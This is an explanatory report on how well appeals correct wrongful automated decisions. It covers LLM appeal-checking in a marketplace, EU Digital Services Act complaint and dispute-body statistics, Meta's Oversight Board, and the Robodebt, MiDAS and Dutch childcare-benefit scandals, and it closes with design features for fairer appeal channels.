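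Du and colleagues argue that checkers often reverse a rejection because they investigate further rather than because they reason better about the same facts. In test cases that ended in a reversal, the files listed an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 in the others. The extra work may have uncovered the mistakes, but checkers might also document more when they have to justify a reversal.

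The first test had only 27 cases, of which checkers had reversed 19. The language model on its own agreed with the checkers 70.8% of the time, while a program that reinstated every seller would have scored about 70%. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the model could ask for more information, and to 95.8% with the full system. The three reported rates correspond to 17, 21 and 23 cases out of 24, but the results for some rival methods fit a total of 27, so the methods may not all have been tested on the same cases. With agreement in 23 of 24 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to almost 100%.

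The marketplace began using the system on live appeals in January 2026. In the first 136 cases, the system agreed with the checker 132 times, or 97.1%, although the paper gives 96.3% elsewhere. It never reinstated a seller whom the checker kept out, which the researchers present as an important safety result. This protects the marketplace from dishonest sellers. Honest sellers need protection from wrongful rejection, and the published figures imply that the system rejected one of the 48 sellers whom the checkers reinstated.

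These results are encouraging if the checkers were right. But the study counts agreement with a checker as success, so if the checker and the system both wrongly upheld a rejection, both would appear correct. Checkers also have internal tools that the system can't use, such as those for arranging a physical check of a warehouse bin.

An automated reviewer may also repeat the errors of the system it reviews. Suppose one system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and a second system reviews the same cases and also gets 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 10 cases, so the second system will catch about 90 of the first one's mistakes. If they learned from the same data and are both wrong in 80 cases, it will catch only 20. The second system is 90% accurate either way, so an affected person can't tell from its overall accuracy how likely it is to catch a mistake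 in their case.

Du and colleagues' study can't measure this risk, because people had made the initial rejections. Joyce's company could measure it by giving the second system closures that staff had investigated and found wrongful, and counting how many it reversed. The test files would have to include the drivers' evidence, as a real appeal would.

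## What do the records of online platforms show?

Online platforms provide far more appeal data than insurers or welfare agencies, because they make billions of decisions about users and European law requires them to publish the results. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database. The European Commission, which runs the database, counted 3.8 billion of these statements in the 180 days before early September 2026. Platforms must also report how many users complained and how often those complaints succeeded.

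Most of these decisions concern a single post or product listing and are not high-stakes, but closing an account can be. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, describes small business owners who lose their livelihood and people who lose all their photos and past messages. Reopening the account may restore the photos, but a business won't recover the orders it missed while the account was closed.

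### Two stages for a closed account

Suppose Joyce lives in the EU and sells cakes through a social media account, and the platform's software closes the account as a suspected scam. Under Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA, she can complain to the platform first and then go to an outside dispute body, or go directly to the outside body.

One such body is Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 explains the procedure. Joyce fills in a free online form within six months of the suspension. Staff check that the centre covers her kind of case, then ask the platform for the last piece of content that led to the suspension. If the platform sends it, they compare it with the platform's own rules and uphold or overturn the decision. A decision takes 65 days on average, and the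 account can stay closed throughout.

A decision by the Dublin-based social media appeals centre is only a recommendation, although platforms must engage with the centre in good faith. The platform pays the centre a fee for each case, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*.

Some people can't use the second stage. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't take cases about hacked accounts, and its Hungarian counterpart has rejected them because it could find no distinct decision to challenge. If a stranger took over Joyce's account and posted scams from it, she would have a strong case for getting it back, but neither body would hear it.

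### 165 million complaints

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026) reported that users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems and that platforms had reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. For comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals in 2024.

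The total counts a closed business account the same as a deleted comment. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. Most reversals are therefore probably cases where a platform conceded that it had misapplied its own rules, which makes the original decision wrongful in the sense used here.

A breakdown by platform is available for the second half of 2025, the first period in which platforms had to use a common reporting template. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog, added up the figures that the largest platforms reported. They decided 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome and reversed 39.1%, but the rates vary enormously:

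| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The higher overall rate doesn't show that platforms made more mistakes in 2025 than before. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without their outcomes, so Maynard left them out. Adding them to the denominator would lower the rate from 39% to 28%. The Commission doesn't explain how it treated complaints without reported outcomes.

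Shops probably have high overturn rates because many of their cases concern product listings, and a seller may be able to fix the problem by sending a missing document. YouTube's low rate may mean that it receives unusually many hopeless complaints or that its reviewers are too strict. The DSA lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones, and YouTube imposed about 1.5 million such suspensions in six months. This number is consistent with both explanations, because YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, and overly strict reviewers would also cause many suspensions.

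### How many decisions were automated, and how many contested?

The Commission's announcement doesn't give the number of the 165 million decisions that were made by software. Its database lists 43% of recent decisions as fully automated, but this figure depends on how each platform labels its own decisions.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million statements of reasons that eight social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of theirs as fully automated, although their separate transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. X claimed to have made nearly all its decisions by hand on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

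Even a reliable figure for the automated share of all decisions wouldn't give the automated share of contested ones, since people might contest decisions by software more often than decisions by staff. The records therefore can't show whether automated decisions are more likely to be reversed.

The share of decisions that users contest is also uncertain. TikTok, for example, decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025. Its transparency report lists 258.7 million actions that it took on its own initiative to enforce its terms, which suggests that users contested about 6%. The public database should list the same number of actions but contains only 169.2 million, which would make the share 9%. Both percentages are rough because some complaints concern earlier decisions or come from people who reported a post that TikTok left up.

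The mismatch also affects the minimum error rate that outsiders can infer from reversals. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, which is 2.8% of its larger count and 4.2% of its smaller one. If it had promised to keep wrongful removals below 3%, outsiders could show a breach with the smaller count but not with the larger one.

Platforms must now also report their software's precision, the share of flagged items that break the rules. For user content, YouTube reports 86%, so about 14% of the items its software flags break no rule. If users whose content was wrongly flagged are more likely to complain than others, more than 14% of complaints should succeed, but only 9.6% do. Reviewers may be upholding mistakes, or users with good cases may be giving up.

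There may also be nothing to explain, because YouTube's complaint total may include advertisements, for which it reports a precision of 96%. Its reported figures are odd in another way too, since they imply that the software finds only 0.15% of rule-breaking user content but more than 99.9% of rule-breaking advertisements.

Smaller platforms also publish appeal counts. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals in the second half of 2025 and rejected 3,935. It reports an approval rate of 42%, but its denominator includes 865 duplicate appeals. Without them, the rate is 47%.

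### Few cases reach an outside body

According to Maynard, users of the largest platforms took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that the platforms decided. Many users had probably never heard of these bodies. Platforms must tell people about them, but Appeals Centre Europe complains that the platforms have made no progress on doing so clearly. In July 2025, a network of dispute bodies asked TikTok to signpost them better. TikTok expected to make changes by the end of the year, but didn't reply when the centre followed up in December.

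HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) reports similar obstacles for people who flag illegal content. Platforms gave incomplete feedback and no reference numbers, and some had no internal complaint procedure. HateAid, which supports victims of digital violence, examined posts that stayed up, not closed accounts. But someone who has lost an account would also struggle to pursue a complaint without a reference number.

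Use of outside appeals is growing quickly. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Over those 12 months it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, meaning they fell within its scope and contained enough information. It issued more than 10,200 decisions. Its staff could review the content in nearly 3,000 cases, and they disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

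That figure combines very different disputes:

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get an account back | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| To get their own content back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| To have someone else's content removed | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

Most of the reviewed cases are in the last row, where people wanted the platform to be stricter. Campaign groups brought many of these in bulk. Three organisations working on hate speech brought more than 1,000 reviewed cases, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. The 59% is therefore a poor measure of how often platforms wrongly punish their own users.

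The best available figure for account closures is 35%, from a small and possibly unusual sample. Platforms control which files the centre sees, and they may find it easiest to send the clear ones. In one case, the centre agreed with TikTok's suspension of a Dutch user over a post that praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. In another, it found that a Romanian user's post was not hate speech, and TikTok accepted the decision.

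Fewer than 150 cases were reviewed and 35% of those succeeded, so at most about 50 people got a ruling, based on the actual content, that the platform had been wrong to suspend them. They were roughly 1% of the more than 5,000 people with eligible disputes. Some of the others were still waiting in March 2026, but many had already received a decision of another kind.

### Winning by default

If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may issue a default decision in the user's favour. It issued 7,378 of these, or 72% of all its decisions. Most concerned suspended accounts. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions.

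The centre says that platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, even when the user has supplied all the agreed details, and sometimes send only the short biography from the user's profile. In other cases, platforms argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21, but the centre disagrees. In 2025, YouTube told reporters that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first files.

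The centre's method may also work poorly for some account closures. The centre asks for the last offending post, but platforms closed most of these accounts under their account policies, which can cover more than posts. If software closed Joyce's cake account because of its login pattern, there might be no post to send, and a reviewer would need to see the signals the software used.

A default decision isn't proof of an error, because nobody has compared the user's content with the rules. Here is what the centre's decisions establish:

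| Type of decision | Number | Was the platform wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | Yes, in the centre's view |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | No, in the centre's view |
| Default | 7,378 | Unknown |

The platforms were wrong in at least 17% and at most 88% of these cases. The higher figure counts defaults as errors. Tech Policy Press (2025) cited a similar figure from the centre's first report. It called it striking that the centre had overturned over three-quarters of 1,500 decisions, but explained that this included cases where the platform had sent nothing.

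The same problem affects Maynard's finding that platforms lost 85.5% of the outside disputes decided in the second half of 2025. He suggests that the cases that reach this stage may be stronger, or that platforms may be too lenient with themselves in internal reviews. Default decisions are a third explanation and probably account for much of the figure.

Defaults may still include many real mistakes. A platform may not send the file because it knows it would lose, or because it has deleted the content and can't send it, regardless of whether its decision was right. The published data don't distinguish between these reasons.

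Default rules can work well when they take effect automatically, as they do for liver patients whose exception requests go unanswered. But if Joyce won by default, she would get only a recommendation. The platform could ignore both the request for the file and the decision, and her account would stay closed. Appeals Centre Europe hears every week from users who have won their cases but seen no result.

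### Do platforms carry out the decisions?

Appeals Centre Europe doesn't know how often platforms comply with its decisions, because they don't consistently tell it whether they have. Of the more than 1,000 decisions it issued for the three hate speech organisations, it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

A Berlin body called User Rights has better records, because it asks platforms for this information in every case. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares its 2025 figures with those of other bodies. The DSA Observatory, a research project that monitors the law, published the review. It isn't an outside audit, because Eder and Russo work for User Rights. Their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice.

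User Rights reports an "effectiveness" rate of 64.9%. It would be easy to read this as meaning that platforms obey about two-thirds of decisions against them, but it counts three kinds of outcome as effective:

- The platform reverses itself early in the proceedings, before User Rights rules.
- User Rights rules for the complainant, and the platform complies.
- User Rights agrees with the platform, so nothing has to change.

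Suppose 100 people complain. The platform gives in early to 30 of them. User Rights rejects another 20 complaints and rules in favour of the remaining 50 complainants, but the platform complies with only 15 of those rulings. The effectiveness rate is 65% (30 + 20 + 15), although only 45 people get what they wanted and the platform ignores 35 of the 50 rulings against it.

User Rights also publishes a second rate, which counts only complainants who got what they asked for. Both rates differ greatly between companies:

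| Company | Handled as User Rights recommended | Complainant got what they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Nearly 90% | 69% |
| LinkedIn | Not given in the review | 53% |
| Meta | About 13% | Below 7% |

The same procedure, run by the same staff, therefore helps most people who complain about TikTok but hardly any who complain about Meta. Cooperation probably explains much more of this gap than differences between the cases do, since Meta also sent Appeals Centre Europe so few files. The two companies' users may bring different kinds of cases, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

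At the start of a case, User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. One platform did so more than half the time, and another about 2% of the time. For some users, the main benefit of the outside body may be that it gets the platform to read their explanation properly. An early reversal can also save them weeks of waiting.

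User Rights also has trouble with missing files. In cases where it needed restricted content from the platform, 66% of its decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the complainant. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings, but in only 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review. The second figure is better evidence of mistakes, though it covers only people who complained.

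### The Oversight Board's first account ban

Meta's Oversight Board started taking cases in 2020 and ruled on individual posts, but it did not rule on the permanent closure of an account until *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers and asked the board whether it had been right to do so.

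The board upheld the ban because two posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, which it considered credible threats of violence. Three other posts also broke Meta's rules. The case provides little evidence about wrongful closures, since this closure wasn't wrongful and the account holder made no statement.

The board was much more critical of how Meta handles account closures in general. Meta had not promptly reviewed either threat. The journalist got the account reviewed only because she knew people at Meta, and the board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. As with cross-check, access to human review depended on who the user was.

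The delay also affected the account holder, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had acted on his violations sooner. Instagram had no temporary suspensions that could have served as a warning. Its main penalty before a permanent ban was to stop users broadcasting live, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers could do. The published rules also contradicted each other, as one page said a 30-day restriction on posting could follow five strikes and another said ten.

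The board learned about other users' experiences from more than 750 public comments. Many commenters said they couldn't appeal or had never received an explanation. Some reported that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, apparently without human review. Others said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content.

Several people who had lost their accounts tried to reach a person by paying for Meta Verified, a subscription that advertises round-the-clock support from an agent by email or chat. They opened new accounts to subscribe, but said they still got no meaningful help. Some then lost the new account too, because Meta prohibits banned users from opening another.

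A paid route can usefully screen out people with weak cases, as the appeal fee does in Shavell's model, only if the fee buys a review by someone who can reverse the decision. These commenters say they got only a conversation. The fee would also exclude people who lost their income when they lost the account.

The board didn't verify these accounts, which can't show how common such failures are. It calls the reports of instant rejections anecdotal.

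Its guidance for the industry nevertheless addresses them. The board says an appeal is not effective if it reruns the same automated process with the same inputs. It wants users to be able to explain their case in writing and companies to prioritise human review in borderline cases. It also asks platforms to publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules.

None of this binds Meta. The board treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations. It upheld the ban, so Meta had no account to restore. About a week after the decision, the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) still listed Meta's implementation as upcoming. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reported that it was unclear whether the company planned substantial changes.

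Meta introduced an AI support assistant earlier in 2026. McConnell says it helps users see why Meta removed their content, what appeal options they have and what happens next. That could help people who don't know how to appeal, but it doesn't give them a human reviewer. The Oversight Board still has no mandate to hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts.

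## Why did appeals fail to stop the large errors in welfare systems?

Unlike Meta's banned users, benefit claimants in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands had a legal right to take their case to someone outside the organisation. In all three places, a government agency still made wrongful demands on tens of thousands of people or more. Most people in Michigan never appealed. Dutch parents reached a court, but it applied the same harsh rule as the agency. Australians often won in a tribunal, but the department kept making demands in the same way.

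### Robodebt and income averaging

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, popularly known as "Robodebt", to recover supposed overpayments of benefits from as far back as 2010–11. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which produced results that were neither accurate nor lawful, according to the summary of the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

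Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the department used the tax office's yearly totals. Its software divided each total evenly across the fortnights, as if the person's earnings never changed during the year.

Suppose Dan, a casual worker, stays on one employer's books for a whole year. He earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and then gets no more shifts. For the other 13 he claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and correctly reports earning nothing. Under the simplified rules of this example, he may earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar. The software calculates:

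- average earnings: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- benefit due: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight
- debt: 13 × (500 − 50) = A$5,850

Dan owes nothing. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people who move on and off benefits don't have them.

Dan could have avoided the debt by sending in his payslips, which might have been five years old by then. If he sent nothing, the software used the average. Some people couldn't answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

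### Hundreds of lost cases

Someone with a Robodebt debt could ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had two levels. From 2016, members of the first level repeatedly ruled against averaging. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. A minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* said there were at least 424 such cases.

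The department neither appealed these decisions nor changed its method. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". First-level decisions normally stayed private, so when one claimant got a debt removed, the next had no way of knowing that the argument had worked. An appeal to the second level would have made the cases public.

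The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that even Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of the department's internal reviews, had not read a key 2017 ruling that the debts could not be legally enforced. The ruling was therefore unlikely to change how her staff reviewed later debts.

The 424 cases amount to about one for every 900 people who lost money. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

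APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, records that the scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. That month the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone and conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. It later refunded the money, settled a class action in 2021 for a further A$112 million in compensation, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

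In 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It also criticised the institutions that should have stopped the scheme. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle, but in March 2026 independent MP Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) was still calling for a law on automated decisions.

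### MiDAS and the people who never appealed

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in 2013. Until August 2015, the agency used this software to accuse people of fraud and set their penalties, often without any employee looking at the file.

Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records can't prove. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit over MiDAS, claimants described how the system turned mismatches into fraud findings. It sent a questionnaire to the person's online benefits account and gave them ten days to reply. Many had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in. If they didn't reply, the software recorded fraud. They then had 30 days to appeal, but some never saw the notice of the fraud finding either. The claimants also alleged that MiDAS spread a quarter's earnings evenly across its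 weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's earnings.

The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $5,000 could owe $20,000 on top of repaying it. The state also garnished wages and seized tax refunds, according to Government Technology.

MiDAS and its operators produced 53,633 fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency, working with the US Department of Labor, later re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The well-known 93% error rate comes from this review of fully automated findings. It does not cover the other 31,206 findings, many of which had some staff involvement.

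In August 2017 the agency announced that a wider review of more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed had led it to reverse about 44,000, or 70%, according to the public broadcaster WKAR (2017). If the total includes the 22,427 earlier cases, the agency reversed about 58% of the remaining cases. Having an employee involved may have reduced the errors, but many remained.

This review found that about seven in ten unappealed decisions were wrongful, so a person's failure to appeal was not a reliable sign of guilt. The records of Medicare Advantage insurers do not show the equivalent share for their own decisions.

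Government Technology reports that judges' decisions on appeal, along with internal records, pointed to faults in the data. It also reports that officials refused to say whether the agency had corrupted records when it moved them from a 30-year-old mainframe. But each successful appeal corrected only the record of the person who brought it.

The agency ended fully automated findings in August 2015, while a federal lawsuit was pending. The Associated Press (2017) reported that in January 2017 a judge approved a settlement that stopped all collection from people with findings from that period, unless staff individually reviewed their case and confirmed the fraud. The state refunded $20.8 million, and in 2022 it settled a separate class action for $20 million.

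A successful review didn't always stop the state from collecting money. A claimant named Christian told BridgeDetroit that the state was still taking money from her even after it had cleared her of fraud.

### A court that shared the agency's mistake

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must later prove that they paid their childcare costs. The tax authority's benefits branch made few checks before 2009. It then began reclaiming several years' benefit at once, which could come to tens of thousands of euros.

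The agency applied an "all-or-nothing" rule. If *A* is the year's benefit and *u* the part of the costs a parent couldn't document, the parent had to repay

all of *A* whenever *u* was more than a trivial amount.

A proportionate rule would have reclaimed roughly the amount a family couldn't account for. One family received €15,937 for 2014 and couldn't account for €2,174, but the agency's rule made them liable for the full sum, about seven times as much. Another parent had to repay thousands of euros because of a €190 gap.

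Parents could file an objection with the agency, then go to a district court, and finally appeal to the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court for these cases. Its administrative judges reviewed their own conduct in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021) ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases") and found that the agency had made little use of the objection stage to correct mistakes and had rarely held hearings. Objections and lower-court cases took so long that in 2016 the Council of State was still ruling on benefits from before 2010.

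The court decided 1,591 childcare benefit cases between 2008 and 2020. In about 1,000 of them, the agency had cut the parents' benefit to zero. The court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

The law didn't say what should happen when parents could document only part of their costs. The court settled the question in 2011 and 2012, when most of the parents in its cases could prove little or nothing. In one case, the family had accounted for €1,600 out of €60,000. The judges then applied the same rule to later parents whose undocumented costs were much smaller. An appeal court learns about a system from the cases that reach it, and the early cases here weren't typical of the later ones.

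Judges at the Rotterdam district court disagreed and applied a proportionate rule. They also wrote to the Council of State, whose judges discussed the letter in 2014 but never answered it. The Council debated the rule at length that year and again in 2016. The Council said it had trapped itself by reading the law in a way that left no room for proportionality.

The court accepted the agency's reading of the law, which gave the ministry a reason to keep that reading. After the court ruled against a parent in December 2012, officials decided to keep reclaiming the full amount, in line with the judgment. A plan to soften this in late 2014 was not carried out, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

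Judges also had an incomplete picture of how the debts would affect families. Dutch law sent disputes about the debt to administrative courts and disputes about collecting it to civil courts. When the Council of State's judges asked how parents would cope, the agency's representatives described affordable payment plans that would usually end after two years. They didn't explain that the agency ignored some of a family's other debts when it decided what was affordable.

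On 23 October 2019 the court reinterpreted the law to require proportionality, and it has since apologised for not doing so earlier. The compensation scheme has its own backlog, with far more objections than the available staff can handle, according to a progress report from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications service.

### What the risk model did, and what the law did

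The discriminatory algorithm often blamed for the scandal explains only part of it. The agency used a risk model to help decide whom to check. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) note in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* that it treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality data.

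The rule the agency applied, not the model, set the size of the debt. A parent selected for a check by lottery would still have lost a full year's benefit over a missing €190. With the same model and a proportionate rule, the agency would still have singled out foreign parents for checks, but their debts would have been far smaller.

The agency also selected people without the model. The parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", Tweede Kamer, 2020) records that the agency's fraud teams investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and knowingly accepted the risk of harming honest ones.

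Parliament shares the blame because it passed the law without a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in distressing or unforeseen cases. The Council of State's advisers recommended the clause in 2004, but the government refused on the grounds that the agency had to work like a machine and exceptions would disrupt it.

Appeals were a poor way to challenge how the agency selected families, because parents who appealed were arguing about their receipts. Even a fair hearing about the receipts would not have revealed why the agency had picked one family rather than another.

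### Why a right of appeal was not enough

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people had to prove | Their earnings in each fortnight | That a mismatch wasn't fraud | That they had paid their costs in full |
| What could happen before an outsider reviewed the case | Debt collection | Fourfold penalties, lost wages and tax refunds | Loss of the benefit |
| What the outside reviewer did | Often rejected averaging | Could reverse the finding | Upheld the harsh rule until 2019 |
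| What one person's win did for others | Almost nothing | Little | Little before 2019 |

Appeals failed in large part because recipients bore the burden of proof. Some people drop out before an appeal in any system. If the agency has to prove its claim, someone who does nothing may still be safe. In these welfare systems, anyone who didn't respond lost automatically, and many of the wrongful decisions were against people who had not replied.

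Stopping benefits before a review could create the evidence used against a family. In 2014 the Dutch agency abruptly stopped benefits for about 235 families and left them to prove their entitlement without telling them what proof it needed, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. One family could no longer afford childcare from September to December. The agency then reclaimed the year's benefit because the family hadn't paid all its childcare costs.

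That family won at the Council of State in April 2019. The national ombudsman had recommended a remedy for the whole group in 2017 and had to repeat the recommendation. The Council of State had already ruled for other parents in the group in 2017, but only a few families had taken their case that far.

More appeals would have helped in Michigan, where most fraud findings proved wrong once someone checked them. In the Netherlands before 2019, claimants would mainly have lost them. Better tribunal members would have made little difference in Australia, where many members already understood that income averaging was wrong.

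### Can settling individual cases keep a bad system alive?

An agency can save money by conceding every appeal. Suppose it has wrongly claimed $2,000 from each of 10,000 people, and 2% of them appeal. Refunding all 200 costs $400,000 and leaves the agency with $19.6 million. Losing one test case about its method could cost it the full $20 million. It therefore has a financial incentive to concede each case before a court can rule on the method.

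In Australia, Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt debt in the Federal Court before Amato's case. The department cancelled the debt after she sued, which left the court with little to decide. The department reduced Amato's debt too, but she had also claimed interest on money it had taken from her tax refund, and her case continued.

From 2015, judges at the Dutch Raad van State increasingly steered parents and the agency towards settlements, and about 100 cases ended that way. The court itself concluded that these settlements were fair to the families but probably kept it from abandoning the rule. It didn't record the settlements or tell the lower courts about them, so other judges couldn't see how often the rule produced results that nobody wanted to defend.

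But settlements can't explain the whole delay. The court had adopted the harsh rule about four years before it began settling cases this way, and it could still have changed course in hundreds of other cases. When it did so in 2019, one reason it gave was that the many cases it had seen over the years had shown how badly the rule hurt people. Appeals therefore helped to end the rule as well as to prolong it. Refusing to settle might have brought reform sooner, but it would have left about 100 families with ruinous debts.

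Even without settling cases, an agency can protect a bad system by using its appeals process to keep people out of court. When Arkansas used an algorithm to cut disabled people's home care, the state argued that they had to finish its internal appeals before suing. The state's supreme court rejected the argument. Pi and colleagues also report that Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted auditing or changing the algorithm.

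The charge fits Robodebt well and partly fits the Dutch case. It hardly fits MiDAS, where so few people complained that the state didn't need to buy them off.

### How typical are these cases?

Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. The Dutch scandal is among them, but Robodebt and MiDAS are not, so the study offers a partly independent check. It covers much more than appeals, including copyright lawsuits and protests against data centres. Five cases concern benefits or medical support from the state, and all of them lasted at least five years:

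| System | Years of dispute |
|---|---|
| Missouri, eligibility for Medicaid | 5 |
| Arkansas, hours of home care | 7 |
| Jordan, cash assistance | More than 7, continuing |
| Netherlands, childcare benefit | 8 |
| Idaho, Medicaid budgets | More than 14, continuing |

Thirteen of the 43 disputes ended in the year they began, although in a few of those the challengers achieved nothing. Pi and colleagues find that organisations gave way quickly when the harm was obvious, it was clear who was responsible for the decision, and a cheap alternative existed. England's A-level algorithm met all three conditions. It also harmed students on the same morning, whereas people with a benefit debt usually learn of it individually, by letter.

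Idaho claimed that its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret. Plaintiffs argued in court that they couldn't contest cuts they couldn't understand, and they won. In 2017 they secured a commitment to replace the system, but the state still hadn't fully done so in 2026.

The same failures recur across countries in these cases, but the cases can't show how often appeals fail. Pi and colleagues began with 87 candidate cases, found through academic studies, news reports and a database of AI incidents that they searched for words such as "lawsuit" and "protest". They chose cases for variety and stopped when further cases added no new themes. They acknowledge that this method favours high-profile disputes.

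The bias could make appeals look either less or more effective than they are. An agency rarely makes the news if it reads its appeals, notices a pattern and fixes its software in a month, or if its victims pay without complaining. In Michigan, the wrongful findings against people who hadn't appealed came to light only because the agency went back through its old cases after a congressman, Sander Levin, pressed for a review.

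## What would make a channel protect people better?

Michigan took wages or tax refunds from some people before it reviewed their old cases and cleared them. A better channel would have delayed collection until someone had checked the accusation, and reopened similar cases once judges began finding faults in the data.

The table lists nine features that could help. "Tested" means that an experiment varied the feature, "observed" means that records from working systems support it, and "reasoned" means that only argument supports it so far.

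| Feature | Failure it answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suspensive effect | The harm happens before the review | Reasoned |
| Notice that names the route | People don't know how to object | Tested, but on benefit claims |
| Access to the evidence | People can't tell what to rebut | Observed in court cases |
| A reviewer with time and authority | Staff confirm what they can't check or change | Observed |
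| First judgement made without the score | The score colours how staff read the file | Tested, but not on appeals |
| Independence | The organisation judges its own mistake | Observed |
| Deadlines with a consequence | The organisation never answers | Observed |
| Binding results | The organisation ignores the ruling | Observed |
| Reopening similar cases | One person's win helps nobody else | Observed |

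### From the notice to the ruling

Suppose Joyce's company let drivers keep working during a three-week appeal. If honest drivers earn $900 a week, the 30 who appealed would keep $81,000 between them. If fraudsters take $500 a week in false bonuses, the 10 who appealed would cost the company $15,000. But fraudsters would now have a reason to appeal even if they expected to lose, and if all 80 did, the cost would rise to $120,000. The company could avoid most of that cost by letting drivers collect fares during the review but holding back their bonuses.

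Giving people notice is relatively cheap. The US tax authority got more people to claim a credit just by sending a second, simpler letter. Joyce's notice should tell her which trips looked suspicious, what proof would help and when a person will reply. She also needs a way to appeal outside the app, because the closure has locked her out of it.

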